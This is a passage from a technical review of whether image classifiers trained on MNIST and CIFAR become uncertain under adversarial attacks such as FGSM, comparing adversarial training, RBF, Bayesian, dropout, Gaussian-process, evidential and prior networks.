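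They do give the confidence for one image, a 7 that the network classified correctly with a confidence of 0.9986 before it was perturbed. At ε = 0.15, the network classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069. They call this "confidently wrong", which seems too strong. That confidence means an entropy between 0.60 and 1.25 nats, at least 40 times the entropy for the clean image. A system that sent uncertain digits to a person could easily have caught this one.

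Other networks fail at much smaller perturbation strengths. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small fully connected networks on only 1,000 MNIST images. Average accuracy over three training runs was 89.3% on clean digits, 66.1% at ε = 0.031, 29.6% at 0.063 and 3.8% at 0.125. The convolutional network of Hummel and colleagues fell to a similar accuracy, 28%, at an ε of about 0.20, which is about three times as large. A single test at ε = 0.1 could therefore measure one network before its entropy peak and another well past it.

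Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, plotted both accuracy and average confidence for fully connected MNIST networks. Average confidence fell as FGSM grew stronger, then rebounded slightly near ε = 0.14. Their explanation for the rebound is the same as the one for the linear model. At first the attack mostly lowers the probability of the right digit, and later it mostly raises that of a wrong one.

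They also varied weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so weight decay had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack. The confidence curves stayed clearly apart, with lower confidence for smaller weights. This fits the earlier calculation, in which doubling the weights and the margin changed only the entropy. Low confidence under attack can therefore result from how a network was trained, even if the network is no better at recognising bad inputs.

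Goodfellow and colleagues reported confidence only at ε = 0.25. Their simplest classifier for all ten digits, a linear softmax regression, misclassified 99.9% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

These averages limit how high the average entropy can be, with the maximum occurring when the other nine digits share the remaining probability equally. The average entropy of the maxout network's mistakes was therefore at most 0.17 nats, compared with at most 0.96 for softmax regression. Entropy would have given little warning of the maxout network's errors at this ε. Results at a single ε can't show whether entropy was higher at smaller perturbations.

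### A network whose entropy kept rising

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) got a very different result in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with FGSM at three strengths and calculated the average entropy for each digit. The table shows their figures converted from bits to nats.

| ε | Average over the ten digits | Lowest digit | Highest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
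| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.37 (the 2s) | 1.57 (the 9s) |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.95 (the 2s) | 2.09 (the 8s) |
| 0.2 | 2.06 | 1.69 (the 2s) | 2.27 (the 1s) |

The rise in entropy was very large, since clean images had entropies as low as about 10⁻⁷ bits, and it began before most answers were wrong. At ε = 0.05 the attack had changed fewer than 35% of the answers for each digit. At ε = 0.2 it had changed about 90% of all answers, and entropy was still rising. The 1s were the most vulnerable, with 99.5% misread, and had the highest entropy, while the 2s were the least vulnerable and had the lowest.

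An average entropy of 2.27 nats is almost the maximum of 2.30, and implies that the average confidence on attacked 1s was at most 19%. The maxout network's mistakes, by contrast, had an average confidence of 97.6%. The wrong answers still followed a pattern, with 52% of the attacked 1s classified as 8s and 69% of the attacked 0s as 5s. High entropy would have been an excellent sign of an FGSM attack on this network.

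The two-class model does not predict entropy this high. Two equally probable digits give at most 0.69 nats, so the network must have spread its probability over many digits. For nearly every image of a 1, all ten logits must have ended up close together, although they were far apart on the clean image.

Part of the explanation may be that the experiment stopped at ε = 0.2, and a larger step might have separated the logits again. Training choices may matter too, since Wei and colleagues found that the same attack behaved differently when they changed the training length, layer sizes or software framework. One of their examples also shows that a larger ε can change which wrong class the network chooses. The network classified an image of a 1 correctly at ε = 0.05, as a 7 at 0.1 and as an 8 at 0.2, with a higher entropy each time.

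On MNIST, ordinary networks made confident mistakes under FGSM at a strength of 0.25, but their entropy revealed the attack at 0.2, so neither result always holds.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues tried some changes to training that might be expected to reduce confident errors, using maxout networks at ε = 0.25. The table adds the highest average entropy possible at each confidence.

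| Maxout network | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | Highest possible average entropy when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% | 0.17 |
| Trained with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% | 0.18 |
| Trained with random changes anywhere between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% | 0.15 |
| Trained on FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% | 0.89 |

Random noise made almost no difference to either the errors or the confidence. Training on FGSM images, an early form of adversarial training, worked far better. It replaces the usual loss with an average over the clean image and its attacked version:

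0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + η, y)

The attack η has to be recomputed throughout training because it depends on the weights, which keep changing. Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With adversarial training, the larger network had an average error of 0.78% on clean digits, against 1.14% without it. The improvement carried over to attacks made on another network. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the images that fooled the original one.

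The remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe as "still highly confident". That description is fair, but an average of 81.4% allows much more entropy than before. The bigger benefit was having far fewer mistakes to detect. These figures cover only the attack used in training.

Adversarial training is less effective when data are scarce. Ismalej and colleagues trained their small networks on FGSM images at the same ε they used for testing. At ε = 0.125, this raised accuracy under attack from 3.8% to 53.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.3% to 85.9%. They also measured how far the attack moved an image's representation in the last hidden layer, after reducing it to three dimensions. The shift was 41% of the typical distance between two clean images in the ordinary networks, and 21% after adversarial training. They suggest that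 such shifts could help detect attacked images, but someone monitoring a live system would not have the clean version for comparison.

Two other ideas did little to protect against the attack. The ensemble of twelve maxout networks was no harder to fool than a single one, and Goodfellow and colleagues don't report its confidence. They also tested a network that learns to model the digit images as well as their labels, to see whether this would teach it what a real digit looks like. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones.

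### Networks that respond only near familiar digits

A linear score keeps growing as an image moves further in the right direction, even if the image no longer resembles anything in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues showed how general this problem is using "rubbish" inputs, which belong to no class. They drew 10,000 images of random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The noise has a typical length of 28, four times that of an unclipped FGSM change at ε = 0.25.

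The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. In nearly half of these errors it predicted a 5, and in none an 8. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8% of the images. Training on noise images reduced the maxout network's error rate to zero, but one FGSM step applied to the noise could still cause an error.

A softmax can't represent "none of these", because its ten probabilities must add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with ten separate outputs that can each take any value between 0 and 1, and the error rate on noise fell to 68%. Li and colleagues made the same replacement and tested the network under FGSM. Confidence was lower than with a softmax, but it began to rise again at an ε of about 0.1, and accuracy fell even further than with the softmax at higher strengths. Separate outputs can all be low at once, but the perturbation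 can still increase a wrong one.

A radial basis function (RBF) network does stop it. In simplified form, each of its units compares the image x with a stored centre μ and outputs

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where β is a positive number that sets how quickly the output falls with distance. The output is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 in every direction, so a long step cannot produce a confident answer unless it leads close to another centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network with no hidden layers. It made no errors on the noise images. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25 it misread 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. A ten-class softmax can never have a confidence below 10%. The RBF network can because its outputs don't have to add up to 1, and the usual entropy formula therefore does not apply to them directly.

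This is the clearest warning in any of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, but the network was also unsure about clean digits, and it still mislabelled more than half of the attacked ones. RBF units compare whole images with a fixed centre, so they generalise poorly to digits with a different shape or position. The team tried to build deeper networks with the same property, but every version that could resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

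Li and colleagues later tried a compromise, keeping an ordinary network for the early layers and replacing the final layer with one of two designs that have no linear weights and no sum rule. As FGSM grew stronger, accuracy levelled off well above that of ordinary networks, and confidence fell without rebounding. The design with more adjustable parameters was slightly more accurate under attack, but also much more confident. Li and colleagues chose FGSM partly because a stronger attack might have hidden the differences between classifiers, so these results may not extend to iterative attacks.

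Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, changed every unit in the network. A finite Gaussian neuron multiplies the output of an ordinary unit by

g = exp(−Σᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)² / σ²)

Here c is the neuron's centre and σ is its range. Within the range the neuron behaves almost normally, and far outside it the output is close to 0. In later layers, g is also multiplied by the largest g from the layer before, so an unfamiliar image drives outputs throughout the network to 0. All ten logits are then 0, every digit has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 nats.

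An engineer can convert an existing network by giving every neuron a σ large enough that nothing changes on the training data. Further training with a penalty on σ² then shrinks the ranges. Grezes did this with an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and accuracy on new digits stayed at about 97%.

Under FGSM, the converted network made about as many confident mistakes as the original at small strengths, and stopped answering at larger ones. After 100 more passes through the training data with a strong penalty, it gave no answer to any attacked image, even when the attack changed each pixel by only one of 256 grey levels. No confident mistakes remained, but an attacker could make the network useless with a change nobody would notice. Grezes found it puzzling that a network that rejected images with such small changes could still recognise new handwriting.

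One pass of retraining was enough to make the networks reject almost all random noise, but they still labelled many handwritten letters as digits with high confidence. On MNIST, Grezes tested only the FGSM attack. In a separate test on networks that recognise spoken words in one-second recordings, finite Gaussian neurons gave some protection against the slower Carlini and Wagner attack, but PGD fooled networks with these neurons as reliably as ordinary ones.

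## Do Bayesian and dropout networks become uncertain under attack?

In 2017, three research teams plotted accuracy and uncertainty against perturbation strength for MNIST networks that average many predictions per image. All three found that FGSM could make such networks much less certain. However, one team considered MC dropout overconfident under attack, while another found it very uncertain.

### Randomness that the network learns

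The simplest Bayesian networks give every weight its own bell curve, independent of the others. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that this is too restrictive, because the true posterior over the weights has a more complex shape. Their method draws the weight from unit i to unit j of a fully connected layer as follows:

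wᵢⱼ ~ N(zᵢμᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²)

Here μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ set the centre and spread of the weight's bell curve. The factor zᵢ is also random, and all the weights leaving unit i share it, so they grow or shrink together. The method produces the z values by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution and passing them through a normalizing flow, which is a chain of reversible transformations. Training adjusts these transformations, so the resulting distribution can have several peaks.

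Dropout fits the same formula. If each zᵢ is either 0 or 1 and the spread σᵢⱼ shrinks to zero, the network loses units at random, but an engineer usually fixes the probability π that zᵢ is 1 in advance. The variance of zᵢ is π(1 − π), which is largest at π = 0.5. Louizos and Welling point out that any other dropout rate would make the predictions vary less and so look more confident.

They trained several versions of LeNet-5 on MNIST: an ordinary network with weight decay, one with dropout at a rate of 0.5, two with independent Gaussian distributions over the weights but different priors, and one with normalizing flows. All of them misclassified between 0.5% and 0.9% of clean test digits. The researchers attacked each network with its own FGSM images and averaged 100 draws per prediction. They left deep ensembles out of this test because those had already been trained on adversarial images.

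The flow network's accuracy fell almost immediately to near chance, about 10% for ten digits, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum of 2.30 nats. These results are consistent, because tiny differences decide the answer when all ten probabilities are nearly equal. Louizos and Welling conclude that the network at least "knows that it doesn't know".

An average entropy so close to the maximum means the network can make few confident mistakes. If the average were 2.2 nats, for example, at most 4.5% of the images could have an entropy of zero. A post office using this network would need a person to read nearly every attacked digit, but it would rarely misdirect a letter without warning.

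The dropout network kept more of its accuracy, but its average confidence stayed above 0.7, which limits its average entropy to at most 1.27 nats. Louizos and Welling call this overconfident, although the average also covers digits the network still classified correctly. If half of the answers were right with a confidence of 0.95 and half were wrong with a confidence of 0.45, the average would be 0.70, even though the network's confidence was low on every mistake. The paper doesn't give the confidence for mistakes alone.

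The same networks also classified images of letters. The flow network was again the least likely to give a confident answer. The ordinary network had a median entropy of almost zero, and the dropout network was between the two. One of the two networks with independent bell curves was also overconfident, so being Bayesian doesn't guarantee that a network will show uncertainty. Training had made most of its weights irrelevant, including 99.5% of those in one layer, and Louizos and Welling suspect that too little randomness remained to produce varied predictions.

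### Dropout networks that grew less certain

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, began with a known weakness of dropout. Its usual training objective penalises the approximate posterior for including weight settings that the true posterior rules out, but not for leaving out settings that the true posterior allows. As a result, the approximation tends to be too narrow and the network too confident.

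They changed the loss to correct this. For one image with label y, K draws and a chosen number α, the new loss is

−(1/α) ln[(1/K) Σₖ pₖ(y)^α]

where pₖ(y) is the probability that draw k gives to the right digit. As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual average of the separate losses. At α = 1 it is the loss of the averaged prediction. If two draws give the right digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 for α near 0, 0.92 for α = 0.5 and 0.69 for α = 1. A larger α punishes the bad draw less, which leaves the draws freer to disagree.

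Li and Gal tested α values of 0, 0.5 and 1 on fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and also trained an ordinary network of the same design. Each dropout prediction averaged 10 draws. FGSM lowered the probability of the predicted digit at strengths from 0 to 0.5.

The ordinary network made confident mistakes. At ε = 0.2, for example, it misread a 7 that still looked like a 7. In this respect it resembled Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network more than Wei and colleagues' ordinary network, whose entropy was close to its maximum at the same ε. The dropout networks were more accurate under attack, especially the one with α = 1. When they made mistakes, their entropy was high, and it kept rising as the perturbation grew.

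A second attack altered images of the digits 1 to 9 in repeated steps of 0.01 to make the networks classify them as 0. The ordinary network confidently classified an altered 7 as a 0. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. When they became confident, the images looked like zeros to the researchers as well.

That last result may be less reassuring than it seems. Forty steps can move a pixel by 0.4, and Tramèr and colleagues found that careful editing within this limit often changes which digit people see, so a confident "0" may be a reasonable answer. The result still suggests that this attack had to change the digit's appearance to make a dropout network confident, but the evidence comes only from looking at examples. Li and Gal say that much more research is needed.

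### Different approximations and measures

Rawat and colleagues tested whether the rise in uncertainty depends on the kind of Bayesian approximation. They compared four methods on MNIST.

| Method | How it represents uncertain weights | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | An independent bell curve for each weight, starting from a prior that mixes two bell curves | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units |
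| Probabilistic backpropagation | An independent bell curve for each weight, updated with one piece of evidence at a time | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
| Variational matrix Gaussian | One distribution for a whole matrix of weights, with correlations along its rows and columns | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
| MC dropout | Random removal of units in the dense layer, at a rate of 0.5 | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 500 units |

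Besides predictive entropy and mutual information, they measured the variation ratio, which is the share of draws whose predicted digit differs from the most common prediction. It reaches 0.9 when the predictions are split evenly among the ten digits.

The variation ratio is easy to interpret, but it ignores how strongly each draw favours its answer. If every draw gives one digit a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, the ratio is 0, although the entropy is 0.69 nats. If four of ten draws reverse those two probabilities, the ratio rises to 0.4, but the mutual information is only about 0.0002 nats because the draws still give almost identical predictions. Since a high variation ratio can mean either that the draws disagree strongly or that each draw barely favours its answer, it is better reported alongside the other two measures.

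With all four methods, all three measures rose well above their values on clean digits as FGSM grew stronger. With probabilistic backpropagation, the rise was steep even at very small ε. The increase in mutual information matters most here because it shows that the draws disagreed more, as researchers had expected for images unlike the training data. Entropy alone can rise even when every draw gives the same uncertain prediction.

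The attack probably did not create this disagreement by accident, because it targeted the average of 100 draws. Uncertainty also rose when Rawat and colleagues made the FGSM images using a separate ordinary network.

They describe the Bayesian networks as confident in the class they predict but uncertain about the prediction itself. This can be true of the separate draws, which may each favour a different digit with high confidence. But the averaged prediction can't be both confident and highly uncertain, because a large rise in entropy or mutual information requires a fall in confidence.

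Random noise produced a similar rise in uncertainty. At a standard deviation of 0.5, Gaussian noise has a typical length of 14 before clipping, the same as an FGSM change at ε = 0.5. The confidence and mutual information of individual images also followed a similar pattern under noise and FGSM. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the networks treat attacked digits as images far from the training data.

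Under noise, uncertainty rose while accuracy fell only gradually, so a strict uncertainty threshold would also reject some noisy digits that the network had classified correctly. High uncertainty in a Bayesian or dropout network therefore may not specifically indicate an attack or an error.

The networks also sometimes failed to recognise that images were far from the data. Rawat and colleagues generated meaningless images whose pixels had the same averages and correlations as MNIST. Both the dropout network and the probabilistic backpropagation network classified many of these with high confidence. The researchers think the dropout network's convolutional design may explain its result.

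### Why the dropout results differ

The experiments on dropout differed in several ways at once.

| | Louizos and Welling | Li and Gal | Rawat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Convolutional (LeNet-5) | Fully connected | Convolutional (similar to LeNet) |
| Layers with dropout | Probably all | Probably all | Dense layer only |
| Draws per prediction | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Label used in the attack | Not reported | The network's prediction | The true label |
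| Source of the gradient | Not reported | Not reported | Average of 100 draws |
| Dropout under attack | Average confidence above 0.7 | Very uncertain | More uncertain than on clean digits |

The conflict may arise partly because the baselines differed. Louizos and Welling compared dropout with a flow network that had nearly maximal entropy, while Li and Gal compared it with an ordinary network that made confident mistakes. An average entropy of 1.2 nats would look low in the first comparison and high in the second. That entropy would also be compatible with an average confidence just above 0.7. Li and Gal don't state an average confidence, so it is unclear how much of the conflict the different baselines explain.

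The difference in the number of draws should have had the opposite effect from the one observed. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the separate entropies, so adding draws tends to raise predictive entropy. Li and Gal used only 10 draws, so they should have found slightly less uncertainty than a team using 100, all else being equal.

The choice of label can't explain much either, because the true and predicted labels agree for nearly every clean digit. Louizos and Welling may well have used predicted labels. They generated their attacks with the CleverHans library, and the *attacks module* in a later version of the library uses the network's prediction unless the user supplies a label.

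The two conflicting studies seem to have placed dropout similarly. Louizos and Welling followed *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), which recommended dropout after every convolutional and fully connected layer. Using dropout only near the output, as was common at the time, amounts to treating only the last weights as uncertain. Li and Gal describe a nearly identical method, with dropout before every layer of weights. Rawat and colleagues used dropout in just one layer and still saw uncertainty rise under FGSM, so the rise doesn't require randomness throughout the network.

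The design of the network is a more plausible explanation, but none of the three teams tested it. A convolutional network reuses the same small filters across the image, while Li and Gal's network had separate weights for every pixel, so the two may extrapolate differently to speckled digits. Rawat and colleagues' result suggests that convolution doesn't by itself prevent a rise in uncertainty. To isolate the effect of convolution, someone would have to train both designs with the same dropout rate and run the same attack on them.

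The source of the gradient could matter just as much. An attacker can take it from one random pass, from an average over many passes or from the network with dropout switched off. If Li and Gal used the weaker single-pass attack, some of the uncertainty they observed might disappear under an averaged gradient. Likewise, if Louizos and Welling used a single pass, dropout might retain less accuracy under an averaged gradient than it did in their test. Rawat and colleagues found little difference between two ways of averaging the gradient, but both used many draws.

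Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy under attack may reflect either a robust network or a weak implementation of the attack. They give their CleverHans software a new major version number whenever they fix a bug that changes published accuracy figures, and they advise researchers to compare only results from the same major version.

Chance differences between trained networks may also affect the results. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network and found gaps where it lacked the uncertainty that a full Bayesian treatment should give. If two networks have gaps in different places, an attack may push images into a gap in one network but not in the other. Repeating each experiment with several newly trained networks would show how much the entropy curves vary.

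More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared the unattacked MNIST digits on which a Bayesian network and an MC dropout network were most uncertain. The two lists overlapped much more than chance would predict, but far from completely, and the overlap varied between digits. Since the methods differ even on ordinary handwriting, there is little reason to expect them to agree on attacked images.

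The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) used FGSM on MNIST, at strengths up to 0.05. Its Bayesian network was the most accurate of four types at the lower strengths but lost much of its accuracy at the higher ones. The experiment measured accuracy but not entropy, so it can't show whether the network also became less certain.

### A Gaussian process as the final layer

In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) replaced the final layer of an ordinary convolutional network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from similar training inputs. When no training inputs are similar, it falls back on a broad default distribution.

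Their hybrid learns one such function for each digit and predicts the digit whose function has the highest value. Each digit's probability is roughly the chance that its function is the highest, given the uncertainty about all ten. Far from the training data, the ten functions have the same default distribution, so each digit has a probability of about 0.1 and the entropy is close to 2.30 nats.

Goodfellow and colleagues' radial basis function network was also less confident on inputs far from familiar digits, but it compared whole images and generalised poorly. The hybrid instead compares the features its convolutional layers extract. It misclassified 0.7% of clean MNIST digits, compared with 1.0% for a similar ordinary network.

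Under FGSM, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. Bradshaw and colleagues suspected that the attack was failing because one step can move an image away from the familiar examples of its own digit without moving it closer to those of another. All ten functions then approach their defaults, and the correct digit may still score slightly higher than the others.

They therefore also tested the hybrid on FGSM images made from the ordinary network. These images harmed its performance more than the ones made from the hybrid. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without that access, so the hybrid's apparent resistance to its own FGSM images was partly due to a weak attack.

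The hybrid still made fewer mistakes on the transferred images than the ordinary network. It was about as accurate as a deeper ordinary network, but its entropy rose much faster and approached the maximum at large perturbations. The perturbation sizes in these experiments are not directly comparable with those in the other studies, because the pixels ran from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.5 equals 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1.

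Bradshaw and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's slower attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. On 1,000 digits, it always succeeded against the ordinary networks but failed 381 times against the hybrid. When it did fool the hybrid, the changes were on average 0.26 larger, on the usual pixel scale, than those that fooled the ordinary networks. The researchers used the attack's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might make it more effective.

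This attack also shows why uncertainty can be misleading when an attacker stops early. On the successful images, the ordinary network's average log-probability for the right digit was −0.718, close to the −0.693 that an exact tie between two digits would give. The network was almost evenly split between the right digit and a wrong one. This happened because the attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, near the point where entropy is highest in the two-class model, not because the network had become better at recognising unfamiliar images.

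A test without an attack gives clearer evidence that the hybrid becomes uncertain on unfamiliar images. Bradshaw and colleagues tested MNIST-trained networks on two other digit datasets, Semeion (handwriting) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). A network that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have an average log-probability of −2.3 for the right answer.

| Test images | Ordinary network: accuracy | Hybrid: accuracy | Ordinary network: log-probability | Hybrid: log-probability |
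|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semeion | 24.9% | 32.0% | −9.6 | −2.8 |
| SVHN | 30.4% | 27.6% | −4.7 | −2.2 |

Both networks were wrong most of the time, but the ordinary one was far more confident in its mistakes. The hybrid did about as well as an even guess, so its output indicated its uncertainty much better.

### From digits to colour photographs

The encouraging results on MNIST did not carry over well to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When Louizos and Welling repeated their FGSM test on five of those classes, every method was overconfident, including normalizing flows.

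They suspect that the larger number of inputs makes it harder for a network to remain uncertain, but they didn't test this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit. By the earlier estimate for networks with typical starting weights, the same ε would shift a logit about twice as far, which could carry an image past the range where its entropy is high. The CIFAR-10 classes are also harder to tell apart, with error rates of 16% to 24% on clean images, so the number of inputs is not the only difference.

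Bradshaw and colleagues had somewhat better results with their hybrid on all ten classes. It generally lost less accuracy than an ordinary network and had higher entropy. But very small perturbations still fooled both networks, and FGSM was more effective against the hybrid than it had been on MNIST.

Part of the hybrid's higher entropy was present without an attack, because its final layer reserves a small share of probability for the classes it doesn't predict. This share was fixed at 0.001 on MNIST, but one version learned a value of about 0.04 on CIFAR-10. That limited its confidence to about 0.96 and kept its entropy at or above about 0.26 nats, even on a clean image that it recognised perfectly, so only entropy above that level could indicate an attack.

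Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the photographs form less distinct clusters in the network's features than the digits do. On MNIST, a step away from one digit can end in a region without training examples, where the Gaussian process becomes uncertain. If the clusters lie close together or overlap, the same step is more likely to end among training examples of another class.

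## Do networks trained to report missing evidence warn better?

Bayesian and dropout networks need many predictions per image to estimate the uncertainty caused by missing evidence. Researchers have also trained single networks to output this uncertainty in one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output an amount of evidence for each digit. An image unlike the training data should then produce little evidence for any digit.

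### From evidence to probabilities

A softmax discards some information. Ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 20 give the same probabilities, so the output can't show whether every digit had strong support or none did. Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU step, so no output is negative. They treat each result eₖ as the evidence for class k and calculate:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σₖ αₖ

pₖ = αₖ / S

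u = K / S

Here K is the number of classes, pₖ is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. If every α is 1, all sets are equally likely. As S grows, the distribution usually narrows around the averages pₖ.

In the paper's example, a network has 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes and none for the others. S is then 40 + 10 = 50, u is 10/50 = 0.2, and the top class has probability 41/50 = 0.82. The table shows three other cases.

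| Evidence | S | u | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 40 for one digit | 50 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 20 for each of two digits | 50 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| 890 for one digit | 900 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The second and third rows have the same u but different entropies, because u depends only on the total evidence and not on how it is divided among the digits. If all the evidence is for one digit, the top probability is always 1 − 0.9u, so u contains no more information than ordinary confidence. An attack that replaces 40 units of evidence for a 3 with 40 units for an 8 leaves u, confidence and entropy unchanged.

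### How training removes misleading evidence

The main part of the training loss is

Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

where yₖ is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. The first term measures the error, and the second measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced too much evidence and less stable results.

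Some evidence for wrong digits can remain after this training. For example, a network may learn that a large round stroke is evidence for a 0, although a 6 can contain one too. If the training set has few such 6s, weakening this link could raise the loss on the 0s more than it lowers it on the 6s. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty. It sets the right digit's evidence to zero, then compares the resulting Dirichlet distribution with the one that has no evidence, using a standard measure of difference called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so the network has time to learn difficult images before the penalty pushes their evidence towards zero.

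Applying these formulas to the example with 40 units gives the following costs.

| Evidence for a training image | Main loss | Penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 for the right digit | 0.04 | 0 |
| None | 0.98 | 0 |
| 40 for a wrong digit | 1.64 | 13.4 |

The loss is therefore much lower when the network produces no evidence than when it produces strong evidence for a wrong digit. Sensoy and colleagues also proved that the error term falls when the right digit gains evidence, and when the wrong digit with the most evidence loses some. These proofs apply to an image with a known label. The loss has no term for attacked images, so training doesn't guarantee that the network will produce little evidence for them, and any such effect has to come from generalisation.

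Removing the right digit's evidence raises the main loss from 0.04 to 0.98, but adding evidence for a wrong digit raises it further, so an attacker has a reason to push the network beyond the uncertain state.

One FGSM step may not raise the evidence for a wrong digit. When a ReLU turns a negative value into 0, its gradient is also 0. If all nine wrong digits have zero evidence on a clean image, the gradient comes only from the right digit. The step then reduces the evidence for that digit without being directed toward any other, which could leave the network uncertain. An iterative attack recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can start increasing a wrong digit's evidence as soon as any appears. High uncertainty under FGSM could therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

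### Evidential networks under FGSM

Sensoy and colleagues followed Louizos and Welling's set-up, comparing their own evidential LeNet with the same five types of network, including dropout and normalizing flows. The evidential network classified 99.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly, about the same as the other networks. The researchers attacked each network using its own weights, increased ε in steps, and plotted accuracy alongside entropy as a percentage of its maximum.

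The dropout network was the most accurate under attack, but Sensoy and colleagues considered it overconfident in all its predictions. They judged that the evidential network balanced accuracy and uncertainty better, with very high uncertainty on its wrong answers. They used entropy instead of u to compare all the networks on the same measure.

As in Louizos and Welling's test, some of dropout's confident answers may have been correct. The accuracy figures also count a prediction with no evidence as an error, although a post office would have a person read the letter in that case. The evidential network may therefore have made fewer harmful mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

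Like Louizos and Welling, Sensoy and colleagues left deep ensembles, which had been trained on adversarial images, out of their comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an evidential network warns better than an ensemble trained only on clean digits.

They repeated the test on five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), on which Louizos and Welling had found every method overconfident. The evidential network was again more uncertain about its mistakes, while the others were overconfident. It classified 83% of clean images correctly, compared with 84% for dropout and normalizing flows and 76% for the ordinary network, so its higher uncertainty didn't come with much lower accuracy.

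*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports an FGSM test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which networks with a stronger penalty on incorrect evidence had higher u on attacked images. However, adversarial training was sensitive to the strength of this penalty and could become ineffective. Increasing the penalty to get clearer warnings may therefore reduce the benefit of adversarial training.

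### Prior networks and unfamiliar training images

Sensoy and colleagues trained their network only on familiar images. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) also used a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but trained it on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The target is a narrow distribution centred on the right class for familiar images, and the flat distribution, with every α equal to 1, for unfamiliar ones.

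Like Smith and Gal, they expect most adversarial examples to lie outside the small region of natural images, which they picture as a thin surface, or manifold. A classifier's decision boundaries extend beyond this surface, so an image may be far from any boundary along the surface but close to one in a direction that leaves the surface. A small attack will probably cross the boundary in that direction, and a larger change will usually move the image further from the surface. If a network is uncertain off the surface, the attacker has to find a "hole" where the class changes but the uncertainty stays low.

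Some adversarial examples remain on the surface and look like natural images near a boundary between classes. Malinin and Gales accept that no classifier can avoid all of these. The argument also depends on which unfamiliar images the network is trained on. Photographs of other objects are still natural images, so training on them gives the network little information about the space off the surface.

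Malinin and Gales tested this on CIFAR-10, not MNIST. They trained one prior network with CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar images. A second was also trained on FGSM images of varying strength, with the flat distribution as the target for those images. They compared both with an ordinary network and MC dropout. All four misclassified 8.0% to 8.5% of clean images.

They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the answer and went undetected. They set the detection threshold so that the attack success rate equalled the share of clean images wrongly rejected. The ordinary network and MC dropout could both detect FGSM, but ten-step iterative attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that threshold, more than 90% of clean images were also rejected, so attacked images usually looked more certain than clean ones.

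The prior network trained on CIFAR-100 resisted FGSM, but iterative attacks still succeeded up to 80% of the time. Adding FGSM images to the training data lowered this peak to 15%. This fits the argument about the surface, though the network had also trained on changes resembling the steps of an iterative attack.

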